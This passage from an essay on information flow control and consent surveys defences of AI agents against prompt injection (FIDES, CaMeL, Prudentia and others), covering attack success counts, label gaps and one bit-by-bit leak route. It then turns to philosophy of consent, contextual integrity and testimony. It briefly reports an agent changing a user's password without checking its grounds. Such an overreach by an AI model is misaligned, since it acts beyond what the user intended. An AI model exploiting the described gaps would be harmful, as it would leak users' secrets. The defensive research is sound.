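| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules cut the basic assistant's completion rate from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 of the lost percentage points. Its lead over the basic assistant grew to 16 points with o1, a model better at planning. In a separate test, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic assistant without rules, and none succeeded once the rules were on.

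Many of the failures were cases where the rules blocked flows that the user wanted. Several banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the assistant's later decisions untrusted, so the rules block the payment that the user asked for. Endorsing the file would have allowed the payment, but no part of the system was authorized to endorse it.

The labels in this test were also unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows all the attacks in advance, so someone has to judge whether to trust each source. Correct labels also don't ensure good decisions. In one task, the assistant was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It decided that a large payment was suspicious without reading what the payment was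 for, and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the model had seen only trusted data.

### Planning everything first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes more in advance. One model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, again without tools, reads untrusted data and supplies values to that program. Nothing the assistant reads later can rewrite the program, though the checks on individual tools may still stop it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on these checks halves CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

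A complete plan also gets longer as the situation becomes less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo. Each had about 40 branches instead of 4, and about 24 of those depended on a language model's answer while the plan ran. Such a plan limits what can happen but leaves much of the choice to the model.

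Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, CaMeL does not mark a value as secret when the program skips the line that would have changed it. This allows the same kind of implicit flow that let the clinic's `notice` variable reveal that a patient was healthy. Second, a loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels tries again whenever a rule blocks an attempt. An attacker who could observe enough attempts might recover a whole secret one bit at a time.

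Their system is a small programming language for assistants in which endorsement is an explicit instruction, so a reviewer can find every use of it. They prove that endorsing untrusted data leaves the protection of secrets intact, and a proof checker has verified the program that runs the assistant. With its rules always on, an assistant written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. These results are better evidence than those from FIDES that strict rules need not halve the number of tasks an assistant can complete, although they cover only banking, one of AgentDojo's four settings.

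### When a rule blocks an action

The early systems mostly stopped when an action was blocked, whereas *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue. It completed between 64% and 91% of tasks in tests built on office workflows and a public set of threats, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets a model that judges the meaning of a message block a release or refer it to a higher authority, but never permit one. This is sensible because an attacker who fools the model can cause a refusal or a referral, but not a leak. *Agent libOS* does not control what a recipient does with information, so it does not solve Ana's problem with her friend.

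Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its software for building assistants. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an option that turns each blocked action into a request for a person's approval. It also notes that a tool the programmer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so forgetting a label has the same effect as granting permission. Jif's faulty library description caused a similar problem twenty years earlier. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but produce more approval requests.

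### Trusting a source or approving an action

How many requests a person receives depends on what they are asked to decide. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an assistant built on FIDES that takes the rules into account when it plans. When Prudentia needs to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text, or it can read it unendorsed and ask for approval of each consequential action afterwards. If an email contains ten things to do, endorsing the email takes one decision, while approving the actions takes ten.

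Kolluri and colleagues compared four assistants on AgentDojo, and the table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The basic assistant needs approval for every consequential action, while the other three need it only for actions that break a rule.

| Assistant | Requests over the whole set of tasks | Tasks completed with no request |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
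| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The Prudentia paper argues that earlier tests made the rules look too restrictive. Those tests didn't let the protected assistant ask for approval, but compared it with an unprotected one that, in real use, would have to ask before most consequential actions. The objection is fair. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approval requests. In a second set of tests, the assistant posted a comment or voted for a post on simulated websites. The basic assistant needed between one and four approvals per task on average. Prudentia needed none, because neither task depends on anything other users have written.

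Prudentia has no matching option to declassify data. Kolluri and colleagues considered adding one but decided against it, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation, and approving individual messages accounts for that better. Ana might reasonably decide once to rely on everything in the clinic's letter, but if she decided once that the letter was no longer private, the assistant could send it to her employer as well as to her friend. If she approves a particular message instead, she can see its content and recipient when it is about to be sent.

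An endorsement also covers more than an approval does. If the email with ten tasks contains a harmful instruction that Ana overlooks, endorsing the email makes the instruction trusted, and the assistant may act on it with any tool for the rest of the job. If she approves actions one at a time, an oversight lets through only one action. But she may read a single endorsement request carefully and hardly glance at the tenth approval request.

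Kolluri and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which is safer, because no people took part. They counted the rule-breaking actions in each successful run and assumed that a person would have approved them. Their security results also assume that a person would review and stop any action caused by an attack. They warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without thinking, and cite earlier research on it, but they do not measure it. Costa and colleagues and *APPA* give the same warning. The counts measure how often a system would interrupt someone, not whether that person would notice an attack.

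In Prudentia, the labels alone determine when an approval request appears, so hidden text cannot suppress it. But the request has to describe the action or the data, and an attacker may supply part of that description and so influence the answer. An approval based on a misleading description violates robust declassification, as Ana did when she handed over the wrong envelope. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker cannot alter, but leave the design to later work.

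Microsoft's approval request currently shows the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft concedes that these approvals are "coarse" and is looking for better ways to explain why the user is being asked. A request that showed Ana the name of a messaging tool and the word "private" would be accurate but of little use, because she would need to know that the attachment is her test results and that the address is her employer's.

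## Disclosure by consent compared with declassification

An approval request protects Ana only if she consents when she approves. If she clicks "yes" without knowing what the attachment contains, or while her employer is watching her, she may not have consented. Philosophers have studied the difference between approval and consent in medicine, sexual ethics and political theory, and their work helps check how closely a permission to disclose resembles a declassification.

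### A power to change what others may do

Many philosophers describe consent as a normative power, a power to change what people must or may do. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares it with promising, because both change other people's rights and obligations by a mere decision. According to Pruss (2022) in *Normative powers*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that such a change happens "normatively" and not "causally". Suppose Ana tells the clinic that it may write to her employer. Her permission means that the clinic no longer wrongs her by writing, even though the letter and the diagnosis are the same as before.

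Declassification looks similar, since `declassify(e)` leaves the value of `e` as it was and changes only its label. The argument for treating the two alike has four premises:

1. Ana has authority over certain flows of information out of her.
2. Consent is an identifiable act with a scope.
3. Within that scope, consent makes permissible what would otherwise wrong her.
4. A declassification has the same form, because an entitled party performs an identifiable act that permits, within limits, a flow that would otherwise break the rule.
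5. Therefore, a declassification can model a disclosure to which Ana consents.

The usual conditions on consent also correspond to the four dimensions of declassification. In this table, Ana has let the clinic tell her employer that she is unfit for night work.

| Condition on consent | Dimension | What Ana agreed to | What her consent does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What | The word "unfit" | The name of the illness |
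| Voluntariness | Who | A note that she chose to allow | A note that she allowed because her employer threatened to dismiss her |
| Setting | Where | A letter from her doctor | A remark by the receptionist at a party |
| Duration | When | One note, before the end of June | A second note in July |

Consent and declassification match least closely on scope. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) defines scope as the range of actions that someone permits by consenting, including what the employer does with the note. Ana may let her employer use the note to plan shifts but not to decide promotions. A "what" policy limits which information is released, not how it is used. A label could express her wish only if it stayed on the note after the employer received it, so that using the note in a promotion decision would need a separate downgrade.

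The premise that consent makes an act permissible is the least disputed of the four, and *Consent and Normativity* calls it nearly universally accepted. But Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes two kinds of account. In the first, consent removes the obligation, so the act no longer wrongs the person who consented, though it may still be wrong for other reasons. In the second, consent only prevents a later complaint, and the act may remain a serious wrong. If the second kind were right, Ana's consent would work like an exception, because the clinic's letter would still break the rule and she would only have lost the right to object.

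Confiding counts against the view that consent is an agreement to overlook a wrong. When Ana chooses to tell her friend the name of her illness, her friend does nothing wrong by listening, so Ana has no wrong to overlook. Accounts on which consent removes the obligation fit this case better. They do not cover whether consenting is wise, just as Li and Zdancewic's guarantee does not cover whether a policy is wise.

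### Secrets with several owners

Ana's authority is clearest when a fact concerns only her, but genetic results concern her relatives too. Suppose her grandfather had a condition that a single faulty copy of a gene causes, and each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting that copy. Ana takes the test, but her mother and sister do not. If she tells her friend the result, the friend can also revise the chances for the other two women:

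| What the friend knows | Chance that Ana's mother carries the gene | Chance that Ana's sister carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the grandfather's condition | 50% | 25% |
| Ana tested positive | 100% | 50% |
| Ana tested negative | 33% | 17% |

Under noninterference, whether Ana leaks information about her mother by telling a friend her genetic test result depends on where the model begins. If the model takes Ana's genes as fixed, changing her mother's genes does not change what Ana says, so there is no leak. If it starts a generation earlier and derives Ana's genes from her mother's, what Ana says does depend on her mother's genes, so there is a leak. Noninterference therefore cannot settle whose secret the result is.

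Labels can express joint ownership once somebody has decided who owns the data. In the decentralized label model, one piece of data can carry the policies of several owners, and only readers whom all the owners allow may see it. If Ana's mother and sister were co-owners of her result, either could stop her from telling her own doctor. Permission would also be hard to get, because asking her mother about a positive result would reveal that her mother carries the gene, which her mother may not want to know. Ana could avoid this by asking before she takes the test.

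The alternative is to treat the result as Ana's alone. Her consent then covers the disclosure, and her relatives have to put up with what others infer about them. A compromise might let her tell her doctor freely but require her relatives' agreement before she publishes the result. She could state each of these policies in advance, so shared secrets do not defeat the comparison with declassification. But they show that Ana's consent settles only her own claim, so if her sister has a claim too, the sister can still say that Ana wronged her.

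### Finding the act and its scope

A programmer can point to the line of code that declassifies a value, but philosophers disagree about whether consent has an equivalent. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise must reach the person it is made to, but argue that consent is an attitude and can exist without being communicated. *Permissive consent* argues that an act of consent cannot be completed in the mind alone, because consent changes other people's reasons in a way that depends on an intention they are meant to recognise. Dougherty argues that consent consists of behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else behaves.

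If consent is only an attitude, a clinic could write to Ana's employer without wronging her as long as she privately did not mind, even if nobody at the clinic could have known. A policy that other people must follow cannot depend on an attitude they have no way of knowing about. The two positions can be partly reconciled by holding that Ana's attitude determines whether the letter wrongs her, but only her behaviour can entitle the clinic to send it, and the comparison with declassification depends on that entitlement.

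The disagreement also affects the scope of consent. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out three accounts that the book compares. Suppose Ana signs a form that lets the clinic send her employer "the standard note". She believes this note contains only "fit" or "unfit" and would not want it to include more. A sample on the form shows that it also names the department, and the clinic assumes she has seen the sample.

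| Account | What determines the scope | Does her consent cover the department's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | What Ana intends to permit | No |
| Successful communication | What she intends to permit and the clinic correctly understands her to permit | No |
| Evidential (Dougherty's) | What reliable evidence supports, including evidence that the clinic has a duty to gather | Probably, if the sample was easy to see and the clinic had no reason to ask |

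In Woodard's example, a host says "Please, bring your dog!" while wrongly believing the guest has a golden retriever. The guest may bring a Labrador, even if the host privately wanted no Labradors, because public meaning outweighs private intention. In software, delimited release is an extreme version of this view, since it treats permission to publish an encrypted diagnosis as permission to publish the diagnosis.

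Woodard finds Dougherty's view unstable. Dougherty holds that nobody consents by accident, yet lets the scope of consent extend beyond what the person meant to allow. Woodard asks why people should control whether they consent but not how far their consent extends. Programs have the same combination because requiring a deliberate mark prevents releases that nobody chose, while fixing the scope by public text lets others know in advance what they may do. The same reasoning would apply to consent.

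Her complaint that the evidential account is hard to use does more damage to the comparison. To apply the account, the clinic must know which evidence Ana would have to accept as reasonable, how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it should try to find out. People in a dispute will answer these questions differently. A declassification policy has a definite scope because someone has already written it as an expression. Most permissions between people have to be interpreted before the model can be applied to them.

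Woodard also observes that Dougherty's justification for his account is too coarse. Dougherty argues that consent matters because the person who receives it can cite it to justify their behaviour. But a clinic that exceeded the scope of Ana's consent and one that obtained her consent by threats would both fail to justify themselves, so this test does not distinguish the two faults. The dimensions of declassification do, since the first clinic breaks a limit on what is released and the second breaks a condition on who controls the release.

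### Tacit and unplanned disclosure

Raz's definition of consent includes some acts that people perform for other purposes. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz counts any behaviour, even an omission, as consent if the person believes, among other things, that it will change someone else's normative situation. In his example, a park has a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors who enter to enjoy themselves can consent to the rules by entering.

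Ana might consent in this way at the clinic by reading a sign in the waiting room that says the staff call patients by name and department, and then sitting down. She stays because she wants to see the doctor, but she knows what the staff may now do. A policy can represent this as a release on the condition that the patient has read the sign and stayed.

The friend who notices Ana's tired face and brings soup does not fit even this definition, because Ana did nothing in the belief that it would change what her friend might do. *How to rethink informed consent* (Manson and O'Neill, 2012) treats consent as a waiver, by which a person sets aside particular obligations that others have towards her. On this view, the friend needed no consent because the friend had no obligation to look away from Ana's face.

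Declassification grants exceptions to noninterference, which bans every flow by default, so each remaining flow needs permission. Consent, by contrast, is needed only for acts that would otherwise breach a duty people owe one another, which is a much shorter list. Without Ana's consent, her friend may notice that she is tired, but may not read her messages or question her sister to learn her test results.

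The model could start from the shorter list of obligations instead of the total ban. Its baseline would then require that the secret not affect others through the routes they are obliged to leave alone, and a declassification would lift one of those obligations. This keeps the form of the argument but gives up conservativity, as Critch's measure of exfiltration does. The model would also depend heavily on the list of obligations, which computer science does not supply.

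Unplanned speech is another hard case. While joking about hospital food, Ana tells her friend the name of her illness without meaning to. She didn't deliberately give permission, so on Dougherty's view she did not consent. Yet the friend did nothing wrong by hearing it, and Ana may later be glad she said it. Her approval afterwards cannot make it a release that a policy had authorised beforehand.

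A looser policy would cover it. Ana could decide that this friend may learn anything Ana tells her aloud and nothing else. The rule limits where a release may happen but not what is released, and it still forbids the friend to open the clinic's letter. Many friendships probably follow a similar rule, though few people have stated it even to themselves. The rule does not protect Ana against the clever question about her test results.

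### Permission and transfer

Manson and O'Neill object more generally to the vocabulary of flows. They think that most discussion of informed consent treats information as content that moves through a conduit from one person to another. This model draws attention to the message and hides the act of communicating. The word "flow" in information flow control reflects the same model.

The objection is partly right about confiding. A friend who finds the clinic's letter and a friend whom Ana tells may narrow Ana's illness down to the same set of possibilities, but she has confided only in the second. By telling her, Ana also asks for discretion and perhaps for a reply. The model can mark a release as deliberate, which preserves part of the difference between the two friends, but it does not represent Ana's request.

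The waiver account still supports the comparison in another respect. Relabelling a value is more like lifting an obligation than sending a message, because both change what others may do without sending anything. When Ana lets the clinic write to her employer, she lifts the clinic's obligation of confidentiality, but the employer learns nothing until the letter arrives. A programmer models this by adding the employer to a label's readers and leaving the clinic to release the information.

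When Ana tells her friend herself, the two steps happen together, and the philosophers' notion of consent is less relevant because nobody else performs an act that needs her permission. The one weak exception is that the friend now knows something she had no right to find out by other means. The argument from consent therefore fits best where somebody else holds Ana's information, as a clinic or a piece of software does. Confiding is better compared to a program that declassifies a value and prints it in the same line.

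Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, uses the name "Gate Opener" for the picture of consent that results from basing it on personal autonomy. Declassification is a simple example of this picture. If part of the value of consent lies in two people understanding each other, declassification omits that part, because a release counts as complete whether or not the recipient understands what it means.

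### Consent that does not count

If Ana's employer threatens her, her consent is worthless, and the release also fails robust declassification because the threat decides whether the note goes out. Deception can instead affect what is released. If the clinic's form describes a note that says "unfit", but an interested party has replaced that note with one that names the illness, that party has influenced what Ana releases, as the assistant did with the envelopes.

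Robustness matches consent imperfectly. It also rejects the friend's gentle question, which does nothing to undermine consent, and it can accept a release made under threat, because it depends only on whether the attack affects the release. Suppose Ana has already decided to hand over the note when her employer, not knowing this, threatens to dismiss her unless she does. The note goes out with or without the threat, so the condition holds. It is less clear whether she consented, and the threat would matter if she had wanted to change her mind.

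*Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty 2020) considers people who do not know what will follow from their choices, which makes coercion harder to analyse. For example, an employer might remark to Ana that the company "remembers who was helpful", and she cannot tell whether this is a threat. Robustness avoids the difficulty because it requires only that the remark not affect the release. But this requirement applies equally if the employer meant no threat, so Ana must still decide which influences to allow by endorsing them.

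Robustness does not rule out ignorance, because a person can be ignorant without any attacker. Suppose Ana agrees that the clinic may inform "occupational health", which she takes to be a department of the clinic but which belongs to her employer. Nobody misled her, she controlled the release, and the information went where the policy allowed. Every condition on the release holds, yet she didn't know what she was agreeing to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* analyses what two people have communicated as the overlap between what the speaker implies and what the audience takes her to imply. Ana and the clinic overlap on the phrase but not on the recipient. Dougherty's principle might still count the disclosure as within her consent if the clinic had good evidence that she understood, in which case she would bear the consequences of the mistake.

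A program has no gap between a label and what someone takes it to mean. The closest equivalent in software is trusted data that is false.

Incapacity raises a separate problem for consent. Suppose Ana is feverish after an operation and tells a visitor everything, unprompted. She owns the information and no attacker steered her, so the release satisfies both the requirement of the owner's permission and robust declassification. In software, a process with the right credentials has authority whatever its state, but a person can keep a right after losing the ability to waive it. Douglas (2025) points out in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?* that someone who has lost the capacity for autonomy can still hold the right against bodily interference. If Ana's right over her diagnosis is similar, then nobody, including Ana, can lift the visitor's obligations that night, and he should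 not repeat what he heard.

A designer could add capacity as a condition on the release, in the style of Chong and Myers:

> Ana —able to decide→ friend

The check could not rely on Ana's word at the time, for the same reason that a service should not rely on a requester's claim about the hour. Someone else, such as her doctor, would have to judge whether she was capable, and anyone with the power to declare her incapable could also use it to silence her.

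### The norms of a setting

So far the argument has taken for granted that the question is what Ana wills. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum denies this. In her theory, contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the social setting in which it takes place, such as healthcare, friendship or work. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) writes such a norm as five items:

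> (*s*, *r*, *u*, *a*, *t*)

In Nissenbaum's theory, information of type *a* about subject *u* goes from sender *s* to receiver *r* under a transmission principle *t*, which is the condition on the flow. The principle is confidentiality when Ana tells her doctor about her illness, and reciprocity when she and her friend tell each other such things. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum 2015) lists many others, including "as required by law", "bought" and "with third-party authorization", and control by the subject is only one of them. Nissenbaum writes that the view that privacy simply is control "mistakes one aspect of the right for its entirety". On this theory, the authorisation model describes a single value of *t*.

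Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, gave parts of the theory a formal version. Their norms are positive or negative, depending on whether they concern allowed or disallowed actions, and they can refer to what people did earlier or must do later. A norm for Ana's clinic might be:

> if the clinic tells the employer whether Ana is fit, then Ana agreed to this at some earlier time.

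Barth and colleagues use temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with ideas such as "at some earlier time" and "always from now on". This lets them express many notions from American privacy laws for health, children and finance, and reduce several compliance questions to problems that standard procedures can solve. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) notes that the logic could state norms about all patients and all messages, but the enforcement covered only a simpler version without "all", which later work extended.

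Contextual integrity permits some flows without consent. Suppose Ana's illness is infectious, and the clinic reports it to the public health authority over her objection because the law requires it. The sender, the receiver, the information and the legal duty all match an established norm of healthcare, so her privacy is intact. A clinic in the United States may also share her full record with another doctor who treats her, without her specific authorisation.

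The theory can also fault a flow that Ana agrees to. Suppose her employer pays a bonus to staff who let the clinic send it their complete medical records. Ana understands the offer fully, does not need the money, and accepts. Diagnoses do not normally pass from clinics to employers for a fee, so the flow breaks a norm. Nissenbaum allows that a new practice that breaks a norm may still be better than the old one, so she compares the two by their effects on the people concerned, by general values such as fairness, and by the purposes of the setting. Ana's consent does not answer Nissenbaum's objection that when access to records is too loose, people avoid diagnosis and treatment, which harms others as well.

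Survey evidence for such cases is weaker than it first appears. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, quotes a finding by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum that people consider commercial use of information inappropriate even when they disclosed it willingly. But someone who discloses a fact has not agreed to its sale, so the sale is also impermissible under a model based on consent, because it falls outside the scope of what the person agreed to. Nissenbaum's argument in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* is stronger. She argues that even with better notices, people cannot understand everything relevant to a true choice at the moment a website asks for one. Their consent has the same fault as in the "occupational health" example, and no condition on declassification detects that fault.

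A defender of the authorisation model can reply that an authorised downgrade needs an entitled party and a stated policy, but the entitled party need not be Ana. For infectious illnesses, the law is the policy and the clinic is entitled to act on it. For the bonus, Ana's authority is incomplete, as it was for the genetic result, because each colleague who accepts makes the others' refusals more revealing. The policy may therefore forbid the sale whatever she wants. The model then gives the same verdicts as Nissenbaum in both cases.

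Douglas distinguishes infringing a right from violating it, so the clinic's report of Ana's infectious illness could also be read as a justified infringement of her right instead of an authorised flow. The two readings differ in what the clinic owes her afterwards. If she never had authority to withhold the report, the clinic owes her at most the courtesy of telling her. If the clinic overrode her authority, it may owe her an explanation or amends. The authorised-flow reading seems right when the duty to report was set out in law beforehand, and the infringement reading when a doctor breaks a confidence in an emergency that no rule covered.

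The drawback of this reply is that "authorised" no longer means "chosen by Ana", so somebody has to decide who is entitled to release what. The obvious basis for deciding is the norms and purposes of the setting, though Diamantis warns that judges will find few clear answers there. They would first have to decide what the setting is, then weigh efficiency, security, freedom and other values without a ranking. Scholars who take this approach compare a search engine to a public library, for example, while its owner might describe its users as customers. A theory based on consent gives some clear verdicts, such as one against a firm that never discloses what it does with people's data. Diamantis does not recommend it, however, and notes that in practice American firms could do almost anything they had mentioned in their terms of service.

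Even when the authorisation model takes its policy from the norms, it covers flows that the norms miss. A temporal norm of the kind above is true or false of a single history, so one can check it by reading the messages people sent. Suppose the clinic telephones patients at work only when a test result is bad, and Ana's colleague at the next desk knows this. On the day results are due, Ana's telephone does not ring. The clinic sent nothing about her, so it broke no norm about sending, but her colleague now knows that her result was good. The silence is an implicit flow, which one can detect only by comparing what happened with what would have happened if her result had been bad.

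## Learning and persuasion compared with endorsement

Ana learned most of what she knows about her illness from other people, and some of them have changed what she wants to do about it. If the authorisation model also covers this kind of influence, each belief or wish she takes from someone else should correspond to an endorsement under a policy she could have stated beforehand.

### Relying on a claim and siding with a desire

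Philosophers often use "endorse" in a different sense that goes back to Harry Frankfurt. In a 1971 essay on freedom of the will, he distinguished wanting something from wanting that desire to move one to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When a person sides with one of her desires, Frankfurt says she identifies with it.

Identification concerns a desire that a person already has, whereas endorsement in the security sense concerns information that someone else supplied. Ana can do either without the other. She relies on her doctor's warning about infections, but the warning leaves her wanting to wash her hands every ten minutes, a desire she would like to be rid of. She also wants a holiday by the sea because of an advertising jingle that she never took seriously, and she is happy to want one.

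Frankfurt held that if a person identifies with the desire she acts on, how she came to identify with it makes no difference to her freedom. A security policy depends on that history, because a label records where information came from. The model can therefore cover a new desire that Ana acquires by accepting a claim, such as the claim that swimming will ease her pain. The jingle that made her want a holiday made no claim, so she had nothing to endorse. A model that counted that desire as a violation would also have to count the tastes, accents and moods that people pick up from each other.

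### A trusted default or a gate

A neighbour whom Ana hardly knows tells her the clinic's front door is locked. Philosophers disagree about whether she may believe this on his word alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), the dominant problem about testimony is whether perception, memory and inference can justify relying on what people say. Reductionists think Ana needs support from these sources, while anti-reductionists think testimony can itself justify belief.

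Tyler Burge, an anti-reductionist, holds that a person may accept whatever someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, explains that Burge calls this right an entitlement. Unlike a justification, an entitlement does not require the person to understand or even be aware of what supports her belief. Burge thinks people rely on perception and memory in the same way. Ana need not look for reasons to doubt the neighbour, since only reasons available to her can cancel the entitlement. Burge also argues that his principle has a basis independent of experience. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, raises three doubts about that argument.

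Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls a blanket right of this kind "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In her view, Ana must assess whether the neighbour is trustworthy about this particular statement, which requires two things:

He is sincere, and if he sincerely said on this occasion that the door is locked, it would be locked.

The definition applies to a single utterance, so even a habitual liar can satisfy it. Ana can accept one statement from someone she does not generally trust, just as an endorsement relabels one value and leaves its source untrusted.

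According to Fricker, Ana may presume that a speaker is sincere, without interrogating him, as long as she stays alert enough to notice any signs that he is untrustworthy. She can do this mostly without being aware of it. She may also presume that he is competent, but only on subjects that nearly everyone gets right, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast or what is in front of them. So she can take the neighbour's word about a door he has just tried. But if he adds that grapefruit juice interferes with her tablets, she needs to know something about his medical knowledge.

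Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed. They compare conversation to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone is watching. They suggest that an utterance may start two processes at once, one that works out why it would matter if the speaker were trustworthy and another that assesses whether the speaker is trustworthy.

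| View | Status of the neighbour's words when Ana hears them | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Default entitlement (Burge) | Trusted | A reason against them that is available to her |
| Monitoring (Fricker) | Untrusted | An assessment that finds no bad sign and, on harder subjects, knowledge of the speaker |
| Epistemic vigilance (Sperber and colleagues) | Provisional | The result of an assessment that began as she heard them |

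On Fricker's view, input must pass a check before it is trusted, and endorsement describes this well. On Burge's view, the neighbour's words are trusted by default, like the output of an unlabelled tool in Microsoft's FIDES, so Ana has nothing to endorse and her policy can only withdraw trust. With vigilance, the check comes after Ana interprets the words but before she relies on them, much as FIDES lets a second model read untrusted text that the main model never sees.

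Sperber and colleagues object to the view that people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. They argue that recognising those circumstances already requires some vigilance.

### What monitoring adds

Herbert discusses Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who believes everything anyone tells her. When an honest speaker tells Polyanna and Ana something true, they form the same belief. If the speaker had shown signs of lying, Ana would have doubted him, but Polyanna would still have believed him.

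Herbert argues that this difference cannot matter to anyone who judges beliefs only by how reliably people form them. Social norms make most speakers honest, so accepting statements without checking usually leads to the truth. He adds that monitoring is reliable only in conditions where blind trust is reliable too. As an invented example, suppose that a poor monitor rejects 10% of all statements, true or false, while a good one rejects 5% of true statements and half of false ones. The table gives the share of accepted statements that are true.

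| Listener | If 95% of statements are true | If 50% of statements are true |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 95% | 50% |
| Poor monitor | 95% | 50% |
| Good monitor | 97.3% | 65.5% |

Where most speakers are honest, even the good monitor gains little. Where half of all statements are false, she does better than the others, but about a third of what she accepts is still false. Herbert considers defending monitoring by requiring the most reliable method available, but rejects this requirement because of its other implications.

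Real listeners may be closer to the poor monitor. Sperber and colleagues report that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behavior, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) concludes from such research that monitoring is on a par with blind trust. These findings count against Fricker's belief that a liar's manner very often shows that he is lying, but less against comparing what he says with what one already knows.

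*Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) replies that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. If so, Polyanna does well only because other people are checking, and she could benefit from their checking without doing any herself as long as nobody singles her out. But a swindler who can choose his victims will choose her, and her average success with honest neighbours will not protect her. Since the security conditions must hold against every attacker, there is reason to include a gate in a model of Ana's boundary even if it barely improves her average success.

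Robust endorsement, in Sabelfeld and Sands's sense, requires that a speaker not influence the decision to trust him, so the gate must not depend on first impressions. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The two sets of judgments had a correlation of 0.73. If such an impression determines whether Ana accepts a claim, a speaker who looks honest influences her decision to trust him.

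### Belief before permission

When Ana sees rain, she believes that it is raining without deciding to. An endorsement is a marked step that depends on a trusted decision, so much of what a person learns would cross their boundary without being endorsed.

Some psychologists have claimed that hearing a statement works in the same way. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues told people that they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. The researchers sometimes distracted people while they were taking in the signal. When tested later, people tended to remember false sentences as true if they had been distracted. Gilbert's explanation was that people first accept a statement and only then, if at all, reject it.

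Sperber and colleagues doubt that this result applies to ordinary conversation, because nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments in 2005 with statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. Understanding a speaker seems to require only tentative trust. The difficulty is therefore serious for perception but less so for testimony.

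One reply is that endorsement does not require deliberation. A login page endorses thousands of guesses without anyone considering them, because a programmer has already set the rule. Ana's trust in her eyes could be such a standing rule. But she followed it before she could have stated it, and no entitled party chose it for her. If she learns that her tablets blur her vision, though, she can amend the rule and stop relying on what she sees at dusk. That change is an authorised act, even though the original rule was not.

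Another reply puts the gate between what seems true to Ana and what she relies on. In one optical illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after Ana measures them, but she can rely on the measurement. Her trusted information would then include her settled beliefs and decisions but not her impressions.

This second reply covers most cases, but an influence can also affect Ana's decisions without becoming a belief. Suppose she dismisses as false a rumour that her surgeon drinks, but it leaves her uneasy, and she finds a reason to postpone the operation. The rumour has changed a trusted decision without Ana endorsing anything, so the model has to count it as a violation. That seems right for a malicious rumour but wrong when a friend's cheerfulness gives Ana the courage to go ahead.

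### When the authoriser changes

Endorsement assumes a party who judges what comes in, but some of what Ana accepts changes how she judges. In this program, `lesson` and `claim` are untrusted:

```
standard := endorse(lesson);
if standard accepts claim then belief := endorse(claim) else skip
```

Once the first line has run, `standard` is trusted, so the decision in the second line is trusted too. Cecchetti and colleagues allow this, so whoever supplied the lesson helps decide what Ana accepts from then on, whether the lesson came from a statistics course or a sect.

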